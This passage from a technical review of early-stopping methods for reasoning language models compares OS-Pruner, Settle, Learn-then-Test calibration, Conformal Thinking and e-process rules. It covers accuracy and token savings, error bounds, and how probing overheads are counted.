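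The table shows R1-Qwen-7B with λ = 0.00005. Each cell gives accuracy and mean tokens. In the "forced" columns, the model must state its answer right after the trace, even when it has finished reasoning, and the token count includes only thinking tokens. In the "free" columns, the model can write an ordinary reply, and the count includes those tokens too.

| Benchmark | Full reasoning, forced | OS-Pruner, forced | Full reasoning, free | OS-Pruner, free |
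|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 88.7%, 1,219 | 88.0%, 496 | 90.6%, 1,443 | 85.0%, 693 |
| MATH-500 | 77.4%, 3,377 | 80.1%, 1,593 | 91.8%, 3,759 | 88.3%, 2,119 |
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | 48.0%, 9,873 | 41.2%, 6,412 | 46.4%, 10,240 | 45.2%, 8,765 |

Ehab and colleagues base their main results on forced answers, where OS-Pruner appears to improve accuracy on MATH-500. But R1-Qwen-7B often finishes its working in the reply, so forcing an answer lowers accuracy on that benchmark by 14 points even after full reasoning. With free replies, OS-Pruner lowers accuracy by 3.5 points on MATH-500 and 5.6 on GSM8K. On the AIME, the model makes up for a short trace by reasoning for about 2,200 tokens in its reply, which cuts the token saving from 35% to 14%.

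The results are more consistent for gpt-oss-20b, which gives a brief answer when told to. With λ = 0.00002 and free replies, OS-Pruner saved about 12% of tokens on MATH-500 and lost 0.2 points of accuracy. On the AIME, it saved about 11% and lost 1.8 points.

A single λ does not suit every benchmark. For R1-Qwen-7B with forced answers, λ = 0.0001 kept accuracy on GSM8K within a point of full reasoning but reduced it on the AIME from 48.0% to 33.0%. In their summary, Ehab and colleagues choose the best λ separately for each benchmark, which an operator handling a mix of questions could not do.

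For R1-Qwen-7B, OS-Pruner clearly outperformed a classifier of the same design trained on correctness. On MATH-500, it scored 81.0% with 1,887 tokens at one setting, while the classifier's best score was 77.7% with 2,786 tokens. For gpt-oss-20b on the same benchmark, OS-Pruner only matched FlashThink, which uses a separate 7-billion-parameter model to judge whether the reasoning is sufficient. Both scored about 92% with about 915 tokens, though that count excludes the judging model's computation.

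### Training the end-of-thinking marker

At each step, a reasoning model already assigns a probability to the end-of-thinking marker, and that probability controls when it stops thinking. *Settle* trains the probability directly, so the finished model needs no probes or extra predictor.

Brown and colleagues sampled 1,000 traces from Qwen3-4B, 20 for each of 50 competition maths problems, and probed each trace at up to 40 points. The target at point j is y(j) = 1 (stop) if the answer has settled by then and 0 (continue) otherwise. In the pie-chart problem, the first correct answer has a continue target because the answer has not yet settled. About 20,800 of the 40,000 points received a stop target.

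The loss has two parts:

Loss = −Σ [w × y × log p + (1 − y) × log(1 − p)] + κ × Σ KL(original ‖ trained)

The first sum runs over the probed points, and p is the probability the model gives the marker there. It trains the model to make p high at stop targets and low at continue targets. The weight w is 0.10 or 0.25, so the loss penalises stopping too soon more heavily than continuing too long. The second sum runs over all other positions in the trace. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the trained model's next-token probabilities have moved from the original model's:

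KL(original ‖ trained) = Σ q(i) log(q(i) / p(i)),

where q(i) and p(i) are the probabilities that the original and the trained model give token i. It is zero if they are identical. The weight κ is 0.2 in the main experiments.

Without the KL penalty, accuracy on MATH-500 fell to 0.03%. The model gave no final answer in 5,995 of 6,000 responses, sometimes repeating the end-of-thinking marker instead. Prompting it for an answer in the unfinished responses raised accuracy only to 1.59%. The first part of the loss depends only on the marker's probability at the probed points, so it does not preserve the rest of the model's output. The exact size of the penalty matters much less, as accuracy stayed between 93.0% and 94.0% with κ between 0.05 and 0.40 and w = 0.25.

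The targets need no answer key because they compare the model only with itself. Brown and colleagues also tried targets based on known correct answers, with nearly the same results. A weakness is that 45.9% of the training traces reached the 8,192-token limit before the model finished, so some answers that counted as settled might have changed later.

One training run took about 56 minutes on a single GPU, far less than the data preparation for TERMINATOR or OS-Pruner. But the operator has to be able to change the model's weights.

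### Settle against lower caps

Brown and colleagues compared Settle with the original Qwen3-4B on MATH-500. They ran the original model under a range of token caps and Settle under the largest, 16,384 tokens, and forced an answer when a response reached its cap. The table is ordered by mean tokens used.

| Policy | Accuracy | Mean tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, cap 2,560 | 80.77% | 2,314 |
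| Settle, w = 0.25 | 93.71% | 2,356 |
| Settle, w = 0.10 | 94.73% | 2,904 |
| Original model, cap 4,096 | 87.70% | 3,115 |
| Original model, cap 6,144 | 91.62% | 3,781 |
| Original model, cap 8,192 | 93.47% | 4,198 |
| Original model, cap 16,384 | 95.73% | 4,869 |

Settle with w = 0.10 is 7 points more accurate than the 4,096-token cap and uses 7% fewer tokens. With w = 0.25, it is 13 points more accurate than the 2,560-token cap at nearly the same length. Settle can also shorten the easy traces that a cap leaves untouched.

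Some of the lead probably comes from how the model answers. A response that reaches its cap gets at most 16 tokens for the forced answer, while Settle's model closes its reasoning and writes a normal reply, which can contain further working. OS-Pruner's results show how much this can matter on MATH-500.

A control experiment also suggests that the timing of the stop does not fully explain the trained model's results. Brown and colleagues shuffled the stop and continue targets so that they no longer marked where answers settled. The model trained on these targets still scored 86.80% with 1,296 tokens, while the original model with a 2,048-token cap scored 78.01% with 1,950 tokens. This was a single run that used different traces and a higher stopping weight, but it shows that a model can beat a cap without learning when its answer has settled.

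There is separate evidence that Settle learns something about timing. Among points with the same number of tokens and a correct provisional answer, Brown and colleagues tested whether the marker's probability predicted that the answer would stay correct. The AUC was 0.70 for the trained model and 0.50, which is chance level, for the original.

### Settle against other stopping methods

The next table compares methods on the same model and benchmark with a 16,384-token cap. A response counts as wrong here if the model does not finish its reasoning, so the accuracy figures differ slightly from those above. DEER's token counts include its trial answers.

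| Method | Accuracy | Mean tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 93.9% | 4,828 |
| Liu and Wang's trained classifier on hidden states | 90.5% | 4,038 |
| DEER, default settings | 94.8% | 3,653 |
| DEER, more frequent checks | 94.8% | 3,153 |
| DEER, looser threshold and shorter limit | 94.0% | 2,795 |
| Fine-tuning on shortened traces | 87.5% | 2,345 |
| Settle, w = 0.10 | 94.4% | 2,904 |
| Settle, w = 0.25 | 93.6% | 2,355 |

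Fine-tuning on shortened traces uses the same data as Settle. Brown and colleagues cut each trace where its answer settled, added the answer, and trained the model to imitate the result. The model's responses became as short as those from Settle with w = 0.25, but its accuracy was 6.16 points lower. Imitation trains the model to reproduce one particular text with one stopping point, while Settle marks many acceptable stopping points without prescribing the text. Adding a strong KL penalty to the imitation method raised accuracy to 93.0% but lengthened responses to 3,884 tokens.

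DEER comes much closer to Settle. With frequent checks, it was 0.4 points more accurate than Settle with w = 0.10 and used 9% more tokens. The difference in running time is larger because DEER has to interrupt the model for its trial answers. On 100 maths problems in batches of 32, Settle took 302 seconds, the original model 324 and DEER 521. Settle generated 38% fewer tokens than the original model in this test but finished only 7% sooner. With one request at a time, Settle reduced the median time from 13.3 to 7.7 seconds.

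### Settle on other models and subjects

Brown and colleagues chose w = 0.10 for Qwen3-4B and used the same value for three other models, each trained on its own traces. The table shows forced accuracy on MATH-500.

| Model | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, Settle | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 95.2% | 94.7% | 39.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 95.7% | 95.5% | 38.7% |
| Nemotron-Nano-8B | 94.8% | 93.1% | 33.3% |
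| R1-Qwen-7B | 93.6% | 91.6% | 31.6% |

The Qwen3 models lose at most half a point, which is within the uncertainty of the test. The other two lose nearly 2 points.

All the training problems are mathematical, so results on other subjects test whether learned stopping transfers. Brown and colleagues ran the same Qwen3-4B models on six more sets of questions, including AMC23, a 40-problem school contest, and Minerva, a set of 272 quantitative reasoning problems.

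| Benchmark | Tokens saved | Mean tokens, original | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, Settle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minerva | 49.1% | 6,536 | 48.2% | 44.5% |
| GSM8K | 43.2% | 2,053 | 95.1% | 94.5% |
| MATH, 500 other problems | 42.7% | 3,803 | 96.3% | 96.5% |
| OlympiadBench | 36.3% | 9,024 | 66.6% | 70.4% |
| AMC23 | 35.6% | 7,617 | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 13.2% | 8,565 | 55.6% | 55.9% |

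On GPQA-Diamond, Settle saves only 13% of tokens and improves accuracy by less than one question out of 198. A good stopping rule should save little there, because answers on that benchmark tend to settle late. But the model may also be stopping less because the questions look unlike its training problems. Settle saves the most tokens on Minerva, where it also loses the most accuracy, 3.7 points. None of the benchmarks tests commonsense.

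Harder maths problems also need weaker pressure to stop. On 128 difficult problems outside the training set, accuracy fell from 85.6% to 80.5% with w = 0.10, but only to 84.6% with w = 0.025. The lower weight saved 8% of tokens on AMC23 and 10% on MATH-500, compared with 41% on MATH-500 for w = 0.10 in the same experiment.

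## Setting a stopping threshold with a bound on errors

An adaptive rule replaces the token budget with a threshold, which is harder to choose because its meaning is less obvious. A confidence of 0.95, for example, does not correspond to any particular error rate. *Conformal Thinking* compares several stopping signals and finds that the threshold needed for a given error rate varies widely between them and also varies between models and tasks.

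In an example from *Thought calibration* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a predictor estimates after each step how likely the current answer is to match the model's final one. The model first reaches the correct answer, 63, at step 38 of 48, where the estimate is 0.717. The estimate falls to 0.479 while the model rechecks its work, then rises to 0.985 at step 41, when the model returns to 63. A threshold of 0.7 stops the model at step 38, and a threshold of 0.9 stops it at step 41. The operator cannot tell from this example how many correct answers either threshold would lose over a thousand questions.

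In statistical calibration, the operator chooses an acceptable error rate instead of a threshold. A procedure then uses questions with known answers to find a threshold that meets that rate.

### Lost-correct risk

The error that matters most to an operator is a correct answer that the model would have given if the software had let it finish. Dong and colleagues define the loss on a question q as

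L(q) = 1 if full reasoning answers q correctly and the shortened version does not, and 0 otherwise.

The lost-correct risk R is the average of L(q) over all the questions the service will receive. Suppose full reasoning gets 150 of 200 questions right. Stopping early loses eight of these but gains three others, where the model would have abandoned a correct answer if it had kept reasoning. The lost-correct risk is 8/200, or 4%, while accuracy falls by 2.5 points. The fall in accuracy can never exceed the lost-correct risk.

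A question can be lost only if the model gets it right with full reasoning, so full reasoning always has zero risk and is a safe setting to fall back on. A limit on all wrong answers would not guarantee a safe setting. Qwen3-8B gets about 38% of GPQA-Diamond wrong with full reasoning, so no threshold could keep its total error rate under 5%.

Wu and colleagues ran into this problem when their predictor of correct answers proved overconfident, which they attribute to questions the model never solves. A predictor of whether the current answer matches the final one generally kept errors within the chosen rates, even on three benchmarks not used for calibration. It also needs no answer key, because the model's own final answer serves as the label.

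### Learn-then-Test

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, developed a general method for choosing settings with a bound on errors. Dong and colleagues apply it to early stopping as follows:

1. The operator chooses a limit ε on the lost-correct risk, such as 5%, and an error level δ, which is the acceptable chance of certifying a setting that breaks the limit. Dong and colleagues use δ = 0.05.
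2. The operator lists the candidate settings from cautious to aggressive, before looking at any calibration results. For LearnStop, their classifier on provisional answers, these are 101 thresholds from high to low.
3. The procedure counts the losses k of the most cautious candidate on n calibration questions and calculates a p-value, p = Pr[Bin(n, ε) ≤ k]. This is the probability of k or fewer losses if each question had a chance ε of being lost.
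4. If p is at most δ, the procedure certifies the candidate and tests the next one. At the first failure, it stops testing.
5. The operator uses the certified candidate with the lowest cost, or full reasoning if none is cheaper.

The same method can certify a fixed budget. The candidates are then budgets, tested from long to short. Dong and colleagues space them 128 tokens apart up to 1,024 tokens and 256 apart beyond that.

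With 99 calibration questions, the number available for GPQA-Diamond, and a true risk exactly at the 5% limit, the probability of no losses would be 0.95⁹⁹ = 0.006. The probability of exactly one loss would be 99 × 0.05 × 0.95⁹⁸ = 0.032, so the probability of at most one would be 0.039. The probability of at most two would be 0.122. A candidate therefore passes at the 0.05 level only if it has at most one loss. The table illustrates a test of fixed budgets with invented loss counts.

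| Thinking budget | Questions lost out of 99 | p-value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 0 | 0.006 | Certified |
| 3,840 | 1 | 0.039 | Certified |
| 3,584 | 2 | 0.122 | Fails, testing ends |
| 3,328 | 1 | – | Not tested |

The 3,328-token budget would have passed on its own, but the procedure never reaches it. The guarantee depends on this strictness. If an operator ran ten independent tests of unsafe settings at the 0.05 level, there would be a 40% chance that at least one passed by luck. With a fixed order, the procedure can certify an unsafe setting only if the first unsafe one in the list passes, and the chance of that is at most δ.

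A simpler correction divides δ by the number of candidates. For LearnStop's 101 thresholds, each p-value would then have to be below 0.0005, which requires at least 149 calibration questions even with no losses. Dong and colleagues found that this correction reduced LearnStop's average token saving from 22.7% to 13.8%. Replacing the binomial p-value with Hoeffding's inequality, a more general bound, reduced the saving to 0.9%. With a 5% limit, Hoeffding's inequality cannot certify any threshold with fewer than 600 questions.

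The procedure guarantees, with at least 95% probability over the choice of calibration questions, that the certified policy loses at most 5% of questions in the long run. The guarantee assumes that users' questions come from the same distribution as the calibration questions. It also applies only to the average, and a user cannot tell which answers were lost.

### Small samples and cautious settings

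With fewer calibration questions, a setting's loss rate on those questions has to be further below the limit to pass the binomial test. The table shows the largest number of losses that passes for a 5% limit.

| Calibration questions | Most losses at the 0.05 level | As a share of questions | Most losses at the 0.025 level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 0% | None passes |
| 99 | 1 | 1.0% | 0 |
| 250 | 6 | 2.4% | 5 |
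| 500 | 16 | 3.2% | 15 |

A rule with a true risk of 3% is within the limit, but it would pass a test on 99 questions only about 20% of the time, and a test on 500 questions about two-thirds of the time. If it fails, the operator ends up with a more cautious rule, which saves fewer tokens but is no less safe. In Dong and colleagues' experiments, the average risk on new questions from the same task never exceeded 3.6% for LearnStop or 3.4% for a fixed budget.

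An operator who tests two families of rules, such as fixed budgets and LearnStop, and deploys the one that uses fewer tokens must test each family at half of δ, or 0.025. With 99 questions, a rule with a single loss has a p-value of 0.039 and no longer passes. On GPQA-Diamond with Qwen3-32B, LearnStop saved 19.2% of tokens when tested alone, but choosing between the two families saved 7.6%.

### Conformal Thinking and the option to give up

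Rules that stop only on a confident answer, such as EAT, can run to the token limit on questions the model cannot solve. *Conformal Thinking*, published in February 2026 and presented at the machine-learning conference ICML that year, adds a lower threshold. After each paragraph, the software returns the answer if the confidence signal is at or above the upper threshold, and abandons the question if the signal is at or below the lower one.

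The lower threshold rises during the trace, so the model has to become more confident on a schedule:

lower threshold = l + (u − l) / (1 + exp(−c(ω − sB)))

Here ω is the number of tokens so far, B is the maximum budget, and l and u are the lowest and highest values the threshold can take. The constant s sets the fraction of the budget at which the threshold is halfway between l and u, and c sets how steeply it rises. With l = 0, u = 0.9, s = 0.5 and cB = 10, the threshold is 0.07 after a quarter of the budget, 0.45 after half and 0.83 after three quarters. A model with a confidence of 0.3 could continue after a quarter of the budget but not after half.

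The method limits two kinds of error. A false positive is a wrong answer returned at the upper threshold, even if full reasoning would also have failed. A false negative occurs when the software gives up on a question the model could have solved. The loss from a false negative is the share of provisional answers from that point on that are correct, so if four of the ten remaining answers are right, the loss is 0.4.

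To allow for the small calibration sample, the method adds a margin to the observed risk:

adjusted risk = observed risk + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

The method keeps the combinations of signal and threshold whose adjusted risk is within the limit, then picks the one that wastes the least reasoning. For the upper threshold, the waste is the share of the budget the model uses after its first correct answer.

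The main test used Qwen3-8B on 1,011 AIME problems, with 50 used for calibration, and was repeated over 40 random splits of the data. The risk on new problems stayed below the chosen limit with the margin, but many runs exceeded the limit without it. However, with 50 calibration questions and δ = 0.05, the margin is 17 percentage points, so no threshold could qualify for a limit below 17%.

The lower threshold is useful when many questions are too hard for the model. The researchers mixed AIME and GPQA-Diamond questions at solvable-to-unsolvable ratios of 3:1, 1:1 and 1:3. At 3:1, the upper threshold provided most of the token savings. At 1:1 and 1:3, many traces never reached it and ran to the end of the budget. Adding the lower threshold in these mixes saved tokens at similar accuracy.

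The guarantee is weaker than Learn-then-Test's. The margin is valid for one threshold chosen in advance, but the method searches many thresholds and signals without a further correction. It also sets the upper threshold before the lower one, and adding the lower one can raise the error rate. Suppose 20 of 100 returned answers are wrong. If the lower threshold removes 10% of the wrong answers and 50% of the right ones, 18 of the remaining 58 are wrong, and the error rate rises from 20% to 31%. The researchers consider this unlikely unless the questions change drastically.

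### E-processes and calibration-free stopping

Lee, Han and Kim (2026), in *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes*, propose a rule that needs no labelled questions. An e-process is a running measure of evidence that works like a gambler's wealth. The gambler starts with 1 and, after each paragraph of reasoning, bets part of the total that the signal is above its recent average:

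E ← E × (1 + λφ)

Here φ is the signal minus its slow moving average, and λ is the share of wealth at stake, between 0 and 0.5. The software sets λ using only earlier values of φ. The operator chooses a level α, and when E reaches 1/α, the software stops the reasoning and returns the answer. The best-performing signal was the number of identical provisional answers in a row, capped at eight and smoothed.

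If the signal has no tendency to rise above its average, the gambler cannot expect to profit. By Ville's inequality, the chance that E ever reaches 1/α is then at most α. This limit holds over the whole trace, so the software can check E after every paragraph without raising the risk of a false alarm. With α = 0.1, E has to reach 10. If φ were 0.4 and λ 0.5 at every paragraph, E would grow by 20% each time and reach 10 after 13 paragraphs. With α = 0.01, the threshold is 100 and E would take 26 paragraphs to reach it. A second e-process grows when the signal falls, and the software gives up on the question if that one reaches its own threshold first.

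The guarantee limits only false alarms, which are stops triggered by random variation when the signal has no real upward trend. If the model settles on a wrong answer and repeats it, the signal does rise, and the guarantee doesn't limit how often the software stops in such cases.

Lee and colleagues measured the lost-correct risk of the rule's early answers, which is how often those answers were wrong on questions that full reasoning got right. The table gives the average over three models. OlympiadBench and DeepScaleR are sets of hard maths problems.

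| Benchmark | Lost-correct risk, α = 0.1 | Lost-correct risk, α = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 17% | 8% |
| DeepScaleR | 23% | 13% |
| OlympiadBench | 26% | 13% |
| AIME | 37% | 20% |

Reading α = 0.01 as a 1% error rate would be wrong by a factor of 8 to 20. The same α can be used on different benchmarks without recalibration, but the risk it gives varies widely between them, and so does its effect on accuracy.

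The signal also often violates the assumption of no upward trend. Lee and colleagues derive a looser bound for that case, α × c, where c measures how much E tends to grow. Their estimates of c for early answers range from 158 to 1,118, so even with α = 0.01 the bound is above 1 and doesn't limit the error rate. They recommend a separate calibration step for applications that need a strict limit on wrong answers.

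In their tests, the rule averaged 57.4% accuracy with at most half the tokens of full reasoning, including those for probes, compared with 44.1% for the best version of *Conformal Thinking* calibrated on 50 questions. Most of this gap comes from giving up on questions. When both methods could stop early only to answer, they scored 56.7% and 54.5%. Full reasoning scored 72.6%, so both methods lost at least 15 points under this token limit.

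### Calibrated rules on a different task

The Learn-then-Test guarantee no longer applies if the questions change. Dong and colleagues certified policies on one benchmark at a 5% limit, then used them unchanged on another with the same model. The fixed budget and LearnStop each exceeded the limit in 18 of 44 benchmark pairs. The table shows the lost-correct risk for Qwen3-8B on four of the benchmarks, with the fixed budget first in each cell and LearnStop second.

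| Calibrated on | Used on GSM8K | Used on MATH-500 | Used on MMLU-Pro | Used on GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 3.2%, 3.6% | 22.6%, 21.6% | 13.0%, 15.2% | 26.3%, 27.4% |
| MATH-500 | 0.0%, 0.3% | 2.5%, 2.9% | 1.2%, 1.7% | 4.0%, 4.2% |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.5%, 1.5% | 6.0%, 8.2% | 3.1%, 3.1% | 9.8%, 5.3% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 0.0%, 1.6% | 0.6%, 5.8% | 0.2%, 1.8% | 1.8%, 1.1% |

Most failures came from moving to a task with longer reasoning. In the 22 pairs where the calibration task had the shorter average trace, the fixed budget exceeded the error limit 17 times and LearnStop 16 times. The worst case was R1-Qwen-7B calibrated on GSM8K and tested on MATH-500, where the two policies lost 50.8% and 45.0% of questions. Moving to a task with shorter reasoning rarely caused failures but wasted tokens. The fixed budget saved 6.7% of tokens on average, compared with 24.3% when it was calibrated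 on the task it was tested on.

LearnStop adapts to each question, but it was no more robust than a fixed budget. Its classifier learns to recognize safe stopping points on one task, and the threshold reflects how often the classifier is wrong on that task. On a harder task, the same score can carry a much higher risk of error.

Dong and colleagues then recalibrated LearnStop by repeating the certification on questions from the new task, changing the threshold but keeping the old classifier. The average risk stayed within 5% in all 44 pairs. Recalibration requires at least 59 labelled questions from the new task, or 72 when the operator chooses between two families of rules. With 25 or 50 questions, the procedure could not certify any early stopping and fell back to full reasoning.

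*Online Reasoning Calibration* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces ORCA, a method that reads the model's hidden states and adjusts its predictor during each trace. Whenever it lets the model continue, it treats the current state as an example of unfinished reasoning and shifts the predictor's weights towards a low score for similar states. Learn-then-Test sets the threshold for the whole procedure, including these updates. With a 10% limit and Qwen2.5-32B, ORCA saved 67.0% on MATH-500, compared with 24.8% for a fixed predictor. Zhou and colleagues report a low error rate, but MATH-500 was not part of the calibration data, so the guarantee does not cover that result.

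An operator may not notice when a stopping policy starts to exceed its loss limit, because stopping early leaves no full-reasoning answer to compare with the one users receive. Dong and colleagues therefore recommend regularly running full reasoning alongside the policy on a sample of questions with known answers, and recalibrating when the measured loss exceeds the limit.

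## Counting tokens so that two policies can be compared

Studies of adaptive stopping usually report how many tokens a rule saves compared with full reasoning. That doesn't show whether the rule is worth using, because a lower limit on every question also saves tokens and needs no monitoring. Dong and colleagues compared LearnStop, a trained classifier, with a fixed budget, allowing each to lose at most 5% of questions. Over 15 combinations of model and benchmark, LearnStop saved 22.7% of tokens on average and the fixed budget saved 20.5%. A comparison with full reasoning alone would have credited the classifier with the whole 22.7%, although a well-chosen fixed budget could have saved most of that.

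### Two forms of matched compute

In a comparison at matched compute, two policies either use the same average number of tokens, to find which is more accurate, or work under the same error limit, to find which uses fewer tokens. The token counts include all overheads.

Brown, Muppidi and Shahout (2026), in *Predictive Scheduling for Efficient Inference-Time Reasoning in Large Language Models*, compared adaptive and equal budgets on GSM8K at the same average number of tokens per question, using a small R1-distilled model. Before the model began to reason, a predictor estimated its chance of being right after 16, 32 and so on up to 256 tokens. An allocator then divided a fixed total among the questions, always giving the next 16 tokens to the question with the largest expected gain. This was more accurate than equal budgets at averages of up to about 96 tokens per question. The order reversed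 somewhere between 96 and 128 tokens, so a comparison at a single budget could have favored either policy. The researchers matched the tokens allocated, which equal the tokens spent only if no trace finishes early.

Comparing policies at the same permitted error suits an operator who has already decided how many lost answers are acceptable. Dong and colleagues use Learn-then-Test to certify each family of policies at the same limit on lost-correct risk, then compare the certified policy from each family that uses the fewest tokens. Two policies with the same limit can still lose different shares of questions. On GPQA-Diamond with Qwen3-32B, the fixed budget lost 1.0% and LearnStop lost 1.8%, and LearnStop saved 14.6 points more tokens. At the fixed budget's actual loss rate, LearnStop's lead shrank to 3.7 points.

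The fixed budget also has to be tuned as carefully as the adaptive policy. When the only candidate lengths were LearnStop's 14 checkpoints, the best certified budget was often longer than necessary because the next shorter one failed the test. A finer grid of lengths raised the fixed budget's saving by 2.7 points on average and by up to 7.0.

Wang and colleagues limit the drop in accuracy instead of the lost-correct risk. They split the questions into five parts and use four to find the policy that uses the fewest tokens while losing at most one point of accuracy against full reasoning. They then test that policy on the fifth part, and repeat the process until each part has been the test set. They select tuned caps and adaptive rules the same way. The one-point limit applies only to the questions used for tuning, so a policy can lose more than one point on the test questions.

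### The average cost of a fixed budget

A fixed budget of B tokens rarely costs B tokens per question. If L is a question's natural length, the average number of thinking tokens is

average cost = E[min(L, B)],

where E is the average over all questions. With a budget of 1,800, a question with a natural length of 600 costs 600 tokens, and one with a natural length of 4,000 costs 1,800. No question costs more than B, and every trace that finishes early costs less, so the average is below B unless the budget cuts every trace. The budget that matches an adaptive rule's average must therefore be longer than that average.

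The gap between a budget of B tokens and the average number of tokens used depends on the spread of natural trace lengths. Raising B by one token adds a token only to traces that are still running, so it raises the average by the share of traces longer than B. If 20% of traces are still running at B, another 100 tokens of budget add at most 20 tokens to the average.

In Brown and colleagues' tests of Settle, Qwen3-4B used an average of 2,314 tokens with a cap of 2,560 and 3,115 with a cap of 4,096. The trained model with w = 0.10 averaged 2,904. Linear interpolation between the two caps suggests that the original model would match that average with a cap of about 3,700. The true value is somewhat lower, because each extra token of cap adds less to the average than the one before. Capping the original model at 2,904 would have given it fewer tokens than Settle and made Settle look better than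 it is.

A model can also use more tokens than its limit if the software lets it finish what it has started. In *Budget Boundary Effects in Test-Time Mathematical Reasoning*, letting the model finish its current attempt after a 4,000-token limit beat a strict stop at 4,000 tokens by 43 points, but it beat a strict stop at 16,000 tokens, which used nearly as many tokens, by only 14 points.

### An invented example

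Suppose a model gets three questions, with invented numbers. All three answers are right once they settle.

| Question | Natural length | Answer settles at |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | 200 |
| 2 | 1,200 | 400 |
| 3 | 4,000 | 3,000 |
| Total | 5,800 | 3,600 |

Full reasoning uses 5,800 thinking tokens on the three questions. An ideal stopping rule, which ends each trace when its answer settles, uses 3,600 tokens, or 38% fewer, and gets all three questions right. A fixed budget of 1,800 tokens per question also uses 3,600 (600 + 1,200 + 1,800), but it gets the third question wrong because it cuts that trace off 1,200 tokens before the answer settles. The two policies therefore use the same average number of tokens but differ in accuracy. The fixed budget also uses tokens on the first two questions after their answers have settled, which doesn't improve accuracy.

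To match the policies on errors instead, the operator needs the smallest fixed budget that loses no correct answers. That budget is 3,000 tokens per question, which uses 600 + 1,200 + 3,000 = 4,800 tokens in total. Ideal stopping uses 1,200 fewer tokens than this budget and 2,200 fewer than full reasoning. Only the 1,200-token saving comes from adapting to the question.

The size of the gain depends on how much the questions differ in when their answers settle. If all three had settled at 500 tokens, a fixed budget of 500 would have matched the ideal rule. Adaptive stopping can beat a well-chosen fixed budget only if answers settle at different points and the rule can identify which questions need more tokens. The ideal rule is also given the settling points in advance, whereas a real rule has to find them.

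### The price of checking

Suppose the rule probes the model every 200 tokens, and each probe takes five tokens. It makes one probe on the first question, two on the second and 15 on the third, which adds 90 tokens. The last probe on each question supplies the answer, so no separate answer tokens are needed and the total is 3,690 tokens.

A probe also has to read the reasoning so far, and what that costs depends on how the operator runs the model. Dong and colleagues express it as a price p, the cost of one re-sent input token relative to one output token. They describe three cases:

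- **The operator runs the engine.** While a model writes, the engine keeps its intermediate results for every token in memory, called the KV cache. If a probe can branch off from this cache, nothing has to be re-sent and p = 0.
- **A provider offers a prefix cache.** The software re-sends the text, but the provider recognises it and charges a reduced rate. If input costs a quarter as much as output and cached input a tenth of that, p = 0.025.
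- **A provider has no cache.** Re-sent text costs as much as any other input, so p = 0.25.

For a policy that probes at B₀, B₁ and so on and stops at Bⱼ, the total cost in output-token equivalents is

cost = Bⱼ + Σ ℓₖ + p × [Σ (P + Bₖ) + Σ′ (P + Bₖ)],

where ℓₖ is the length of probe k and P is the length of the prompt. The sums Σ run over all probes up to and including j. The sum Σ′ leaves out the last one, because it covers the calls that resume the reasoning after each probe that did not stop it. A fixed budget that cuts a trace makes one probe and never resumes, so it costs B + ℓ + p(P + B).

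In the invented example, not counting the prompt, the probes re-send 200 tokens on the first question, 600 on the second and 24,000 on the third. Resuming re-sends another 200 on the second question and 21,000 on the third, for a total of 46,000 input tokens. These input tokens cost as much as 1,150 output tokens at p = 0.025 and 11,500 at p = 0.25. The latter is about twice the 5,800 tokens of full reasoning. The table gives the total costs, including five tokens for each final answer.

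| Policy | Correct | p = 0 | p = 0.025 | p = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full reasoning | 3 | 5,815 | 5,815 | 5,815 |
| Fixed budget of 1,800 | 2 | 3,615 | 3,660 | 4,065 |
| Fixed budget of 3,000 | 3 | 4,815 | 4,890 | 5,565 |
| Ideal stopping, probes every 200 tokens | 3 | 3,690 | 4,840 | 15,190 |
| Ideal stopping, probes every 1,000 tokens | 3 | 4,625 | 4,875 | 7,125 |

With a discounted prefix cache, ideal stopping costs about the same as the 3,000-token budget. Without a cache, it costs more than letting the model finish, even though its stopping decisions are always correct. Probing every 1,000 tokens halves the cost at the highest price but wastes tokens at p = 0, because the model keeps writing past the settling point until the next probe.

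The same thing happens in Dong and colleagues' record of the question about Allen's age. Stopping at 768 thinking tokens after six probes comes to 796 tokens at p = 0, compared with 1,065 for full reasoning. The probes and resumptions re-send 3,328 tokens of reasoning, which adds 832 at p = 0.25 and brings the total to 1,628.

These prices reflect bills better than waiting times, because an engine processes input tokens much faster than it generates output tokens. Dong and colleagues ran LearnStop on their own server with the prefix cache switched off, so every probe and resumption processed the reasoning again. With Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, the time per generated token was still only 4% higher than with full reasoning.

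### Overheads that are easy to miss

Probe length matters when a stopping rule makes ten probes per question. Dong and colleagues' probes, which end at the first line break, average between 4 and 11 tokens. Without that stop, some models also explain their answer, and a probe can average more than 40 tokens. The way probe tokens are counted can change which policy saves more. For Qwen3-8B on GSM8K, LearnStop saved more tokens than the fixed budget when Dong and colleagues counted the tokens up to the line break, but fewer when they counted every probe as 48 tokens.

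Checks also use tokens on questions where they never lead to a stop. Wang and colleagues' adaptive policies request an answer from Jev every 500 tokens. Wang and colleagues count all of these calls, including those on traces that later finish naturally. They add up the cost in dollars because Jev's input tokens and a reasoning model's output tokens have different prices. Brown and colleagues count DEER's trial answers, the short prompts that request them and any generated text that DEER discards. They leave out input processing, which amounts to assuming p = 0.

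Training a stopping rule also uses tokens once, to generate the full set of training traces and probes. Dong and colleagues estimate that, where LearnStop beats the fixed budget, it saves that many tokens after 2,170 to 5,210 requests. The estimate excludes the resources needed to obtain correct answers for the training questions.

The averaging method can also change a result. When a model reasons for 1,500 tokens and Jev answers, Wang and colleagues put the cost at 34.5%, the mean of 35 percentages, one for each pair of model and benchmark. The average cost in dollars is $1.29 per 1,000 questions compared with $4.44, or about 29%. The 29% figure gives more weight to the most expensive pairs, where the percentage saved tends to be larger.

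### Replaying stored traces

Most of these comparisons replay stored traces. The researchers let the model finish its reasoning once on each question and save the text. Software then probes the model at each checkpoint in the saved trace and records where each rule would have stopped. The model writes a final answer from that point, and the researchers count the tokens the rule would have used.

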